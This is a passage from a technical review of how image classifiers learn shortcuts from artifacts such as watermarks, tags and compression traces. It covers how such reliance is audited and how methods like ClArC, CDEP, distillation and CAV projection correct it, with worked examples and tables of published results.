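To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on skin images without microscope edges. They then audited it on image sets in which the correlation between the edge and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. On every set, ICON assigned the edge less than 1 per cent of total importance in the last two layers. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent, and two CAV methods also assigned the edge substantial importance.

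They repeated the test on a network that had learned the edge as a shortcut, using a timestamp that had appeared in no training picture. As the timestamp coincided with the edge more often, ICON's figure again stayed below 1 per cent. One CAV method stayed at about 9 per cent, and the other varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent depending on the auditing set. Adebayo and colleagues had found few false alarms with TCAV, perhaps because their test lacked such correlations.

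ICON also responded when a network learned the artifact. Across ten networks trained with the edge on 0 to 90 per cent of melanomas, the edge's importance in the final layer rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. This percentage isn't the share of diagnoses that depended on the edge. Even in the network trained with edges on 90 per cent of melanomas, accuracy was only 7 points higher on pictures with planted edges than on clean ones.

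Clark and colleagues' results show that an unfamiliar mark can affect a classifier's output, contrary to Rane and colleagues' assumption that artifacts absent from training have no importance. ICON's rule for shared variation could also hide a real shortcut if the artifact and the class almost always occur together in the auditing set. The researchers tested ICON's response to real shortcuts on a set where the correlation between artifact and class was only 0.30.

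In a network that estimates age from brain scans, where nobody had planted an artifact, a probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age. ICON instead ranked the scan date highest, though it accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation. A separate statistical test found that the predictions depended slightly on the scan date, beyond age and the other leading concepts, but found no significant dependence on employment status. About 22 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. Unexplained variation can come from an artifact missing from the list or from a listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. Rane and colleagues recommend checking how much variation is unexplained and using targeted tests to confirm the concepts that ICON identifies.

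### Pitfalls of inserting and removing an artifact

Insertion and removal tests provide more direct evidence than relevance maps, but an edit can change more than the artifact. A grey box over a tag introduces a new object, and a pasted tag may have unusually sharp edges. If an auditor re-saves only the edited images, they also differ from the originals in compression. The classifier's output may then change because the edited image is abnormal rather than because the tag was added or removed.

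One control is to make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches between X-rays. Pasting in a scrambled tag of the same size and contrast shows whether any conspicuous mark would have the same effect. Repeating the test on a model trained without the artifact helps separate a learned shortcut from a general disturbance caused by the edit. The auditor should also save the edited and unedited pictures in the same way.

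A removal test can miss a shortcut when a model has two clues that can replace each other. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" if it detects either a tag or a grey border. Removing either one from a picture with both changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Removing both, or inserting each one separately into other pictures, reveals the dependence. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem for tests that remove a feature and retrain the model. The new model may reach the same accuracy by using another feature, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that the original model ignored the removed one.

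An auditor can't erase a trace that covers the whole picture, but can often change it, for example by saving the same photographs at several compression settings. To test the effect of the camera, the auditor needs photographs of the same scene from different cameras.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that classifiers keep using visual cues after removal. Their main experiment removes the cue inside the network, so the finding does not undermine tests that remove it from the picture itself. They ran each classifier on a picture and on a copy without the cue, then replaced the internal values at the cue's original location with those from the copy. In early layers, this reversed most of the cue's effect. By about 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, it typically no longer did, because information about the cue had spread to other locations. The cues were backgrounds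 and accompanying objects, so watermarks might behave differently.

A classifier's prediction for an edited picture depends only on the new pixels, but the quality of the edit still matters. In one comparison, Wang and Lu edited the cue out of the picture, and the prediction still differed from the one for their reference copy. The remaining difference was 36 per cent of the original difference on bird pictures and 41 per cent on car pictures. A perfect edit would have left no difference, so this remainder probably reflects the editing method.

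### From a suspicious map to a count

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the relevance maps before the real audit. Developers train a model that has to use a known artifact, then check that their chosen maps reveal it. If the maps can't reveal a planted compression trace, a clean-looking map of the real model is no evidence that the model doesn't rely on compression.

In an audit, a relevance map or a cluster of maps suggests a possible artifact. Inserting and removing the artifact in randomly chosen pictures, with suitable controls, shows whether it affects the classifier's answer. If removing the tag from 300 randomly chosen tagged horse pictures makes the classifier miss the horse in 90 of them, the estimated rate of such misses is 30 per cent, give or take about 5 points.

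Counting how often the artifact appears in the whole dataset then shows how much this matters. If 2,000 of 10,000 horse pictures have the tag, the classifier recognises about 600 of the horses (6 per cent) only because of it. Errors on pictures without horses need a separate calculation. If inserting the tag makes the classifier label 40 per cent of these pictures "horse", and 100 of 100,000 have the tag in ordinary use, the tag would cause about 40 false positives. On a website where a tenth of such pictures have the tag, it would cause about 4,000 per 100,000.

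## Changing the data or the training objective

Once an audit confirms that a classifier relies on an artifact, developers can change the training images so that the artifact no longer predicts the class. Alternatively, they can keep the images as they are and change the training objective to penalize the network for relying on the artifact.

### Deleting, cropping and filling in

The simplest correction is to delete the affected pictures and retrain. This would remove about 110 of the 561 PASCAL horse pictures, and the 47 per cent of benign ISIC skin pictures that have a coloured patch. Anders and colleagues point out that deleting pictures also discards useful features, a serious loss when data are scarce. If most pictures in a dataset have the mark, developers can delete the unmarked ones instead.

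Deleting the mark from the training data prevents the network from learning to use it as a clue, but doesn't teach the network to ignore it. An unfamiliar watermark can still disrupt a classifier's predictions, as Clark and colleagues found with images of cats and dogs.

Cropping is simple and works well for marks at the edge, such as the on-screen information around a heart scan, but it can't remove the characters across the middle of ImageNet's carton pictures. Boland and colleagues note that cropping medical images to the relevant region requires knowledge of both the task and the likely shortcuts. Masking random parts of each picture doesn't require this knowledge, but it may hide a small sign of disease and leave the artifact visible.

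Developers can also paint over the mark. In the pregnancy scans, filling in the calipers from the surrounding pixels worked better than covering them with black boxes. How much of the original picture developers can recover depends on the mark's opacity, α:

marked pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × mark

A white mark (255) at half opacity changes a pixel value of 100 to 177.5. Anyone who knows the mark and its opacity can solve for the original value. At an opacity of 0.9, a rounding error of 0.5 in the marked pixel becomes an error of 5 in the recovered one. At full opacity, the pixel is 255 whatever was underneath, so the software has to generate a replacement.

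Image generators can now make such edits automatically, but the edits need checking. In tests in *Peel, Don't Whack*, a text-guided editor damaged the object in at most 0.3 per cent of pictures, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type. Edits that change the object are rarer but more harmful. In a network trained with edits to the background alone, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent when 5 per cent of the edited bird pictures had the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label. With edits to both the background and the watermark, the network tolerated more such errors.

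### Pasting the mark onto every class

Instead of removing a mark, developers can add it to the other classes until it carries no information. This avoids having to reconstruct the pixels under an opaque mark. Suppose horses, cars and boats have equal numbers of pictures, and the tag appears on a fifth of the horses:

| Class | Tagged before | Tag pasted onto other classes only | Tag pasted onto a random fifth of every class |
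|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Car | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| Boat | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |

Before any tags are pasted, the tag is 200 times as common on horses as on cars, so it adds 5.3 to the log-odds of "horse" over "car". If the tag were equally common on both, it would add ln(1), or 0. Pasting it onto a fifth of the images in every class, including horses, leaves it 1.8 times as common on horses as on cars, so it still adds about 0.6.

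The pasted tags must also look like the real ones. If they are sharper than the real ones or always in the same place, the network can learn to tell the two apart and keep using the real tags as a clue.

Anders and colleagues call their version of this method augmentative class artifact compensation (ClArC). They first tried it on their coloured-MNIST networks, some of which classified only about 10 per cent of digits correctly when every test digit had the colour. They trained the networks further with a fifth of the digits in every class coloured. All the networks then did almost as well on the fully coloured test set as on the ordinary one, where their accuracy was about 99 per cent.

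They then applied it to the artifacts they had found in ImageNet. They cut each artifact out of an affected picture by hand and pasted it onto training pictures from a subset of 100 classes, usually at a rate of 20 per cent. They fine-tuned a VGG16 network on these pictures for 10 epochs (passes through the training set), and a control network in the same way on unaltered pictures. They tested both networks on the original validation pictures and on copies that all had the artifact.

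The correction clearly helped with the carton characters and the jigsaw pattern. On pictures with the jigsaw pattern, the control network's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected network's recovered to about 50 per cent. The correction helped slightly with the mannequin heads on the stole pictures, and little or not at all with the garbage-truck watermark, the Alibaba mark or the stole pictures' rounded corners. Accuracy on the original pictures did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

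The correction could help little in the last three cases, because adding the artifact had hardly hurt the control network's performance. Training crops probably often cut off the Alibaba mark, which is also a poor clue to cartons because images in many classes have it. Anders and colleagues found the garbage-truck result surprising, since relevance on that watermark did fall after the correction. The watermark may have helped the network recognise unclear garbage trucks but been too weak to make it classify other objects as garbage trucks. Such an effect would barely change average accuracy over 100 classes.

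The carton characters are large and central, so they remain visible after cropping. The jigsaw outlines cover much of the picture and are often the only sign of the class. That result is harder to judge, because a person might also call a panda covered in puzzle-piece outlines a jigsaw puzzle. Both tests used the same copy of the artifact as training did, so the gains don't show that the network would be unaffected by a different watermark.

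### When a successful correction lowers the score

Anders and colleagues warn that removing a shortcut can lower measured accuracy, because a test set with the same artifact rewards the shortcut.

In the earlier example with weak object evidence (v = 1), ignoring the tag lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. Nearly all the loss comes from tagged horses, where accuracy falls from almost 100 to 84 per cent. Accuracy rises from 5 to 84 per cent on pictures of other things with the tag pasted on.

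A fall on the ordinary test set could also mean that retraining has damaged the classifier. The rise on the pasted pictures and a control network with the same amount of extra training both help distinguish the two explanations. The ordinary ImageNet score can't show the drop for cartons, because none of the validation cartons has the central watermark.

Developers usually choose the training settings that score best on validation images. If those images contain the artifact, this method favours settings that only weakly correct for it.

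### Penalising relevance in forbidden regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, left the pictures unchanged and added a penalty to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. For each picture, a person or a program marks the pixels that should not matter. The loss is

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × gₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if picture n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the predicted probability. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if pixel i is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and the sensitivity gₙᵢ is how quickly the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes changes with that pixel. The last term discourages large network weights θ.

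If two forbidden pixels have sensitivities of 0.03 and −0.01 and λ₁ = 1,000, they add 1,000 × (0.0009 + 0.0001) = 1 to the loss. The first term adds about as much when the network gives the correct class a probability of 37 per cent.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network classified 99.6 per cent of the training digits correctly but only 55 per cent of the test digits. When the squares were marked as forbidden, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level of a network trained on plain digits.

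They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal, to avoid relying on a misleading validation set. A λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the network to guessing.

The sensitivity describes only the effect of a small change to a pixel, and pasting in a tag is a large change. It can also be close to zero when the network is very confident, even if the tag is what makes it confident. Training also takes more computation and more than twice the memory, because the computer has to calculate how the sensitivities change with each weight.

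*Interpretations are useful* (2019) avoids much of this cost with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). As a picture passes through the network, the method splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen region and a remainder. At the end, the two parts add up to the class score. If a score of 5 consists of 3 from the patch and 2 from everything else, the method penalises the 3:

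loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σₛ |β(xₙ, S) − tₙₛ|

Here β is the contribution of region S, put on a probability scale, and t is its target, which is zero for a patch.

The researchers tested both penalties on the ISIC skin images, using a VGG16 network with its early layers fixed. They located the coloured patches automatically by finding areas that differed from a typical white person's skin tone. This avoided labelling by hand but could mistake darker skin for a patch. The table gives averages over three training runs. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer warnings that were correct.

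| Training | AUC, test pictures without patches | F1, test pictures without patches | AUC, all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Pictures with patches deleted | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

CDEP did best, but only slightly better than deleting the pictures. The older penalty may have done badly partly because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings.

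This test also can't show whether either penalty prevents the most dangerous error, missing a melanoma beside a patch, because the archive has no such pictures.

Anders and colleagues raise a more general doubt, based on other researchers' finding that a network's relevance maps can change almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. Training might therefore clean up the map without removing the network's dependence on the artifact, so an insertion test is necessary afterwards. Penalizing a region also does little against compression or camera traces, because they cover the object as well.

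### Learning from a cleaner teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Boland and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on a fifth of the data, selected to be balanced between classes and free of the artifact they had planted in the remaining images. They trained the student on those remaining images.

They attached a small classifier to several layers of each network and used the loss

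loss = ordinary classification loss + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the student's and teacher's predictions at layer i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives a disease a probability of 60 per cent and the student, having detected the artifact, gives it 99 per cent, the divergence is 0.46. At 65 per cent it is only 0.005. The loss therefore discourages confidence that the teacher can't find a reason for.

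The researchers compared several layers because artifacts affect them differently. Faint noise across the whole picture made a network overconfident from the earliest layers, while a small square did so mainly in later ones.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much the share of sick patients detected differed between pictures that followed the planted link and pictures that went against it. In training, the planted artifacts matched the class 95 per cent of the time. CutMix replaces part of each picture with part of another. GroupDRO uses group labels to give more weight to the groups with the most errors.

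| Training | Chest X-rays, noise | Chest X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 91.2 | 95.9 | 86.1 |
| CutMix | 97.5 | 32.5 | 92.2 | 31.1 |
| GroupDRO | 98.6 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Distillation | 37.2 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary, on data without the artifact | 13.1 | 2.0 | 40.9 | 5.6 |

Distillation greatly reduced the difference for both kinds of artifact, but a large difference remained for noise on X-rays. Distillation also had an advantage over ordinary training and CutMix because it used information about which images were clean.

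The last row shows a limit of deletion. A network trained without noise still had a 41-point difference on skin images, perhaps because noise hides fine texture. The distilled student, which was trained with noise, did much better.

Someone has to find the clean pictures for the teacher. In the chest X-ray experiment, a fifth of the training set was about 580 pictures, few enough to check by eye for a square or a tag. Checking them for invisible traces of a camera or scanner would require good provenance records.

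### Does fixing one shortcut strengthen another?

Li and colleagues found that correcting a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a set of artificial images that each show a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95 per cent of the time. The experiment controls two shortcuts at once, although both are parts of the scene rather than artifacts.

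The researchers trained networks with GroupDRO, using labels for one shortcut or both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a shortcut pointed to the wrong type of car:

| Labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
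| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting one shortcut more than doubled the damage from the other. A developer who tested only the labelled shortcut would have missed that increase. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that evaluations mainly check for known shortcuts.

The ImageNet evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with altered pictures. Adding watermarks to the retraining pictures reduced the loss of accuracy on their watermark test from 25.4 points to 5.8, although a watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 14 points, down from 30. Changing the textures or backgrounds increased that gain to 36 points, though the rise from 30 amounts to only three test pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that changing a picture's texture can leave its watermark just as visible or make it stand out more.

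*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) offers an explanation of how correcting one shortcut can hurt accuracy when another is misleading, even if the network doesn't rely more on the second. In its simplified model, the evidence from the object and the shortcuts adds up, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Suppose the object contributes 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. If only the background is misleading, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the answer is right. Making the network ignore the watermark lowers the total to −1, and the answer becomes wrong because the watermark no longer offsets the background. When both shortcuts are misleading, the same correction raises the total from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves, although the answer is still wrong.

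In bird photographs with a planted watermark, training the network to ignore the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. But accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5 to 85.8 per cent, and correcting both shortcuts raised it to 98.2 per cent. On UrbanCars, correcting either shortcut also reduced the drop in accuracy when both were misleading.

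Li and colleagues' solution, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture has and weights the layers accordingly. This reduced the carton effect to 10 points and made the network less dependent on texture and background, but developers have to know in advance which shortcuts to include.

Stojnić and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern for camera and compression traces. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, in addition to its usual alterations:

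| Measure | Usual alterations | With blur, colour changes and greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Amount of resizing identified | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Camera manufacturer identified | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Accuracy gap, JPEG | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Accuracy gap, resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap in matching scenes, camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
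| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% |

Together, the alterations reduced sensitivity to every trace but lowered object recognition accuracy by 0.9 points. Blur alone reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but had little effect on camera traces. The combination also improved accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent, which suggests that the network relied more on shape.

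Stojnić and colleagues say that this contradicts Li and colleagues, but the two studies changed different things. JPEG compression, resizing and camera processing all affect fine detail and colour, so the same alterations can weaken the traces of all three. A watermark, a texture and a background are separate features, and hiding one leaves the others available. Stojnić and colleagues also trained the whole network, whereas Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer in their ImageNet experiments, which can reweight the encoder's features but can't change them.

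Another experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack* supports this distinction. A network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Training it to ignore four of them did not protect it against the other four. Its accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on pictures where only those other four were misleading.

Both findings could hold for the same network. Blur that removes compression traces would leave large watermark letters readable, so a network could become less sensitive to the camera while still relying on the watermark. Running Stojnić and colleagues' networks on ImageNet-W would test this.

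## Suppressing an artifact inside a trained network

Retraining a large network is expensive, and developers who download an encoder often don't have its training images. They can instead find out how the network represents an artifact and suppress that representation, leaving most or all of the weights unchanged.

These corrections work on activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next. If a watermark shifts the activations of every picture that has it in roughly the same direction, a concept activation vector (CAV) estimates that direction.

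### Finding the artifact's direction

As in a concept-based audit, a developer fits the CAV to one layer's activations for pictures with and without the artifact. Both sets should come from the same class, because a direction fitted to tagged horses and untagged cars would also separate horses from cars. Anders and colleagues train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the two sets by the widest possible margin, and scale its weights to length 1 to get the CAV.

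A linear classifier trained to separate a layer's activations for images with and without an artifact learns the weights that best tell the two sets apart, and these can point in a different direction from the change the artifact causes. Suppose the layer has two activations. The artifact adds 1 to the second, and differences in lighting add the same random amount to both. A good classifier subtracts the first activation from the second to cancel out the lighting, so its weights are proportional to (−1, 1), while the artifact's direction is (0, 1).

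A pattern CAV avoids this problem by measuring how the activations change with the artifact:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

Here a is the list of activations, and q is 1 for pictures with the artifact and 0 for the rest. If a share p of the pictures has the artifact, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two sets' average activations, and the variance is p(1 − p), so the pattern CAV is the difference between the averages. In the example, the lighting averages out and the result is (0, 1). Delzer and Bender found that pattern CAVs usually led to better corrections than SVM weights.

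But the difference between averages also includes everything else that distinguishes the two sets. For instance, a pattern CAV for the rounded corners on ImageNet's stole pictures would also capture the blue stole that appears in all of them.

### Projecting the direction out

Let x be a picture's activations, v the CAV scaled to length 1, and z a reference point, usually the average of the pictures without the artifact. The number vᵀx measures how far x extends along v, so x has two parts:

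x = vvᵀx + (I − vvᵀ)x

The matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The part vvᵀx lies along v, and the rest is at right angles to it. To suppress the artifact, we keep the rest and replace the part along v with that of the reference point:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Every picture now has the same component along v, because vᵀh(x) = vᵀz. Later layers can't use that component to tell pictures apart.

For example, suppose the first coordinate measures evidence about the object and the second measures the artifact, with x = (3, 4) and z = (1, 0.5). If v = (0, 1), the projection gives (3, 0.5), which removes the artifact and keeps all the object evidence. If the CAV is misaligned, with v = (0.6, 0.8), then vᵀx = 5 and vᵀz = 1. The projection then subtracts 4v, or (2.4, 3.2), and gives (0.6, 0.8), which reduces the object evidence from 3 to 0.6.

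A misaligned CAV also harms pictures that never had the artifact. With the same v, a clean picture at (3, 0.5) moves to (2.28, −0.46). A misaligned CAV can also leave part of the artifact behind. In the lighting example, projecting out the classifier's direction turns the artifact's shift of (0, 1) into a shift of (0.5, 0.5), which later layers can still detect.

### Three ways to use the direction

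Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), one of Anders and colleagues' ClArC methods, has a version that works on activations instead of pixels. During fine-tuning, it adds the artifact's direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class, so that the direction no longer helps to predict the class. The developer freezes the layers up to the layer where the direction is added, because otherwise the network could start to represent the artifact in a different direction.

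Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts the projection into the network as an extra layer. It needs no retraining, although fine-tuning the later layers can help. Because the projection applies to every image regardless of class, it also suppresses the feature in classes where it is legitimate evidence.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction:

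loss = ordinary classification loss + λ(g · v)²

The list g gives how fast a weighted sum of the class scores rises with each activation. If g = (2, 3) and v = (0, 1), the penalty is 9λ, and halving the sensitivity to the artifact reduces it to 2.25λ. Setting a class's weight in the sum to zero exempts that class from the correction. Unlike the penalties on forbidden pixels, this one doesn't require anyone to mark where the artifact is. But with the misaligned v = (0.6, 0.8), the penalty would discourage the network from using the object too.

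### Results on ImageNet and skin images

Anders and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with the activation version of A-ClArC, applying it at the input, at layer 4 or at layer 10. The corrected networks were as accurate as the control network on ordinary pictures. When the researchers added the artifact's direction to every test picture, the corrected networks were far more accurate than the control, and the one corrected at the best layer was almost as accurate as on ordinary pictures.

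This shows that training made the networks insensitive to the CAV, but not that the CAV represented the artifact. The same test is even less informative for P-ClArC, because the projection cancels any amount c added along v, so h(x + cv) = h(x) even if v is a random direction.

The researchers therefore used relevance maps to check what each CAV responded to, and which parts of the picture mattered less after the correction. The best layer depended on the artifact:

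| Artifact or other feature | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn laptop lid | The lid's outline lost relevance | Parts of the design printed on the lid lost relevance too |
| Rounded corners on stole pictures | The corners lost relevance | Mostly the blue stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some |
| Mannequin heads | The CAV also responded to the stole | The CAV responded almost only to the head |
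| Bare torsos in swimming-trunks pictures | The CAV's map was diffuse | The torso lost relevance and the trunks gained some |

Fixed marks were easier to isolate in early layers and variable features in later ones, as in the clustering of relevance maps, but Delzer and Bender found this rule of thumb unreliable. When they used P-ClArC to correct a hair-colour classifier that relied on a person's sex, the best layer was 4 for one version of the dataset and 6 for another.

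Better evidence that P-ClArC works comes from MNIST digits, some of which the researchers coloured to create an artifact. The corrected networks did better than the originals when half or all of the test digits were coloured. Projecting out a random direction instead severely reduced accuracy, even on white digits.

They also applied P-ClArC to a VGG16 network trained on the ISIC 2019 skin images, where coloured patches appear only beside benign moles. Adding the patch's direction at layer 10 lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "benign mole" from 0.51 to 0.94. In three example pictures, P-ClArC made the patches less relevant and the moles more relevant to the network's output. At layer 4, it sometimes made the mole less relevant too.

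These probabilities come mostly from pictures the network had trained on, and the researchers did not test the dangerous case of a melanoma with a patch beside it.

A CAV fitted on one class may also fail on another. Anders and colleagues tried to suppress the influence of shirt collars in a network that classified faces as male or female, using a CAV fitted only to pictures of men. The CAV also responded to uncovered ears. In pictures of women with collars, the correction did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance and sometimes increased it.

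### Side effects

*SwordBench* measures the harm that projection does to pictures without the artifact. The researchers projected CAVs out of the final output of three encoders and recorded the change in accuracy of a small classifier trained on that output. For watermarked ImageNet pictures, they also measured how much of the accuracy lost to the watermark was still missing after the projection. SVM weights and differences between averages had opposite strengths:

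| Measure | Encoder | SVM weights | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change on faces without the feature | DINOv2 | 0.02 points | 15.3 points |
| Accuracy change on skin images without the artifact | DINOv2 | 1.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Watermark damage remaining, "husky" on cats | SigLIP | 39% | 11% |
| Watermark damage remaining, "church" on goldfish | SigLIP | 69% | 19% |

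How the researchers chose the pictures probably explains much of this pattern. For faces, the classifier had to recognise men, and the CAVs represented 39 other attributes, such as baldness. The pictures without an attribute were chosen at random. Bald people in the dataset are mostly men, so the difference between the averages for "bald" and "not bald" partly describes men, and removing that difference damages the classifier. For watermarks, the researchers used two copies of each picture that differed only in the watermark, so the difference between the averages contained little besides the watermark.

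*SwordBench* also sets the component along v to zero instead of to the clean pictures' average. This can shift clean pictures unnecessarily, so P-ClArC might do less harm with the same CAV. The watermark results are less certain than they look as percentages, because each gap between the two methods is only two or three test pictures.

Projecting out the SVM direction recovered almost none of the accuracy lost on blurred and noisy pictures, even though the SVM weights identified these pictures perfectly. Subtracting a direction can't restore the detail that blur destroyed. A direction's success at detecting an artifact is therefore poor evidence that a correction based on it will work.

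### Limiting the correction

Reactive ClArC, a more recent member of the ClArC family, aims to reduce side effects by correcting only the affected pictures. For instance, a network could apply the projection only when vᵀx is unusually high. With the misaligned CAV in the example above, the clean picture at (3, 0.5) would keep all its object evidence, but the marked picture at (3, 4) would still lose most of its object evidence. A watermark too faint to trigger the correction would also continue to influence the answer.

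Another way to suppress an artifact is to remove individual units, as Bykov and colleagues did in *Mark My Words* with the encoder features most sensitive to Chinese characters. Removing one unit is the same as projecting out a direction along a single coordinate, with the reference point at zero. The method is simple and needs no retraining, but it works well only if the artifact affects a few units that do little else.

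If an artifact's direction across two units is (0.6, 0.8), removing the second unit leaves the 0.6 component in the first and deletes whatever else the second unit represented. One VGG16 filter, for example, responds to both lettering and whiskers.

### Training a layer to hide compression traces

Compression and camera traces may not lie along a single direction. Stojnić and colleagues instead add a linear layer to a finished encoder and train it to hide the traces. They save ImageNet pictures with different JPEG settings, so they know the setting of every picture without any manual labelling. Training then alternates between two steps:

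1. With the new layer fixed, they train a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output.
2. With the classifier fixed, they train the layer to make the prediction as uncertain as possible.

The second step uses a loss with three parts. The first keeps the layer's output similar to the encoder's original output, to preserve information about the objects. The second pushes apart the outputs for pictures with the same setting. The third maximises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the classifier's prediction of the setting. With two settings, entropy rises from 0.06 for a prediction of 99% to 1% to its maximum of 0.69 for an even split.

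The researchers applied this to encoders trained on captions, on class labels and on images alone, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The settings became harder to predict from the encoders' output and interfered less with object recognition. Although the training used only one kind of trace, the encoders also became less sensitive to others, and they performed no worse on other tasks.

A linear layer doesn't always remove an artifact's trace from the activations permanently. If the layer only shrinks the trace, a new classifier can recover it with larger weights. To eliminate the trace, the layer has to give the same output for activations that differ only in that trace, which may also erase useful differences between images.

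### A comparison on small, biased datasets

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other corrections:

- GroupDRO, the group-weighting method, here continues the training of the finished network on all the pictures.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from every group.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to alter pictures until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the real class has stayed the same, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

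They reused the datasets from their test of SpRAy's group labels. Apart from one medical dataset, each had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the two-sided versions, each class had only ten exceptions to the shortcut, eight for training and two for validation. In the one-sided versions, only one class had rare exceptions, and the other was evenly split.

One task was to recognise smiling faces, which usually had a bolder watermark than the other faces. In the two-sided version, an uncorrected ResNet-18 classified 94 per cent of the validation pictures correctly. On a test set with equal numbers from the four groups, its accuracy was 51.3 per cent, barely better than guessing.

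The table shows average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them.

| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark (two-sided) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, watermark (one-sided) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Cancer, colour cast (two-sided) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
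| Cancer, colour cast (one-sided) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions tested, but it did not help at all on the one-sided cancer data, and the researchers could not tell why from the altered tissue images. P-ClArC and GroupDRO usually improved accuracy less, but they were the only methods to raise the average on all nine versions.

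A classifier's average accuracy can improve while it still fails on one group. On the two-sided watermark task, accuracy in the worst group was 51.2 per cent with CFKD, 27.6 with P-ClArC and 4.8 with GroupDRO.

CFKD had an advantage in this comparison because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information about the right answer that the other methods lacked. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on pictures kept out of the original training, but Delzer and Bender had no such pictures to spare, so on most datasets they used 32 pictures from the original training. The network usually classified all of these correctly, which left almost no errors to learn from. Earlier studies found that both DFR and GroupDRO worked well on larger datasets with hundreds of exceptions.

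### Missing labels and biased validation data

All of these methods except CFKD need group labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct group labels with ones from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's average on the two-sided watermark task fell from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent, while P-ClArC's fell only from 65.9 to 64.6 per cent.

RR-ClArC's fall was mainly due to the researchers using mislabelled validation pictures to select a version of the network, not to the CAV. Another version, corrected with the same SpRAy labels but different settings, did about as well on the test set as the best one with correct labels. The researchers didn't select it because a worse version scored better on the mislabelled pictures.

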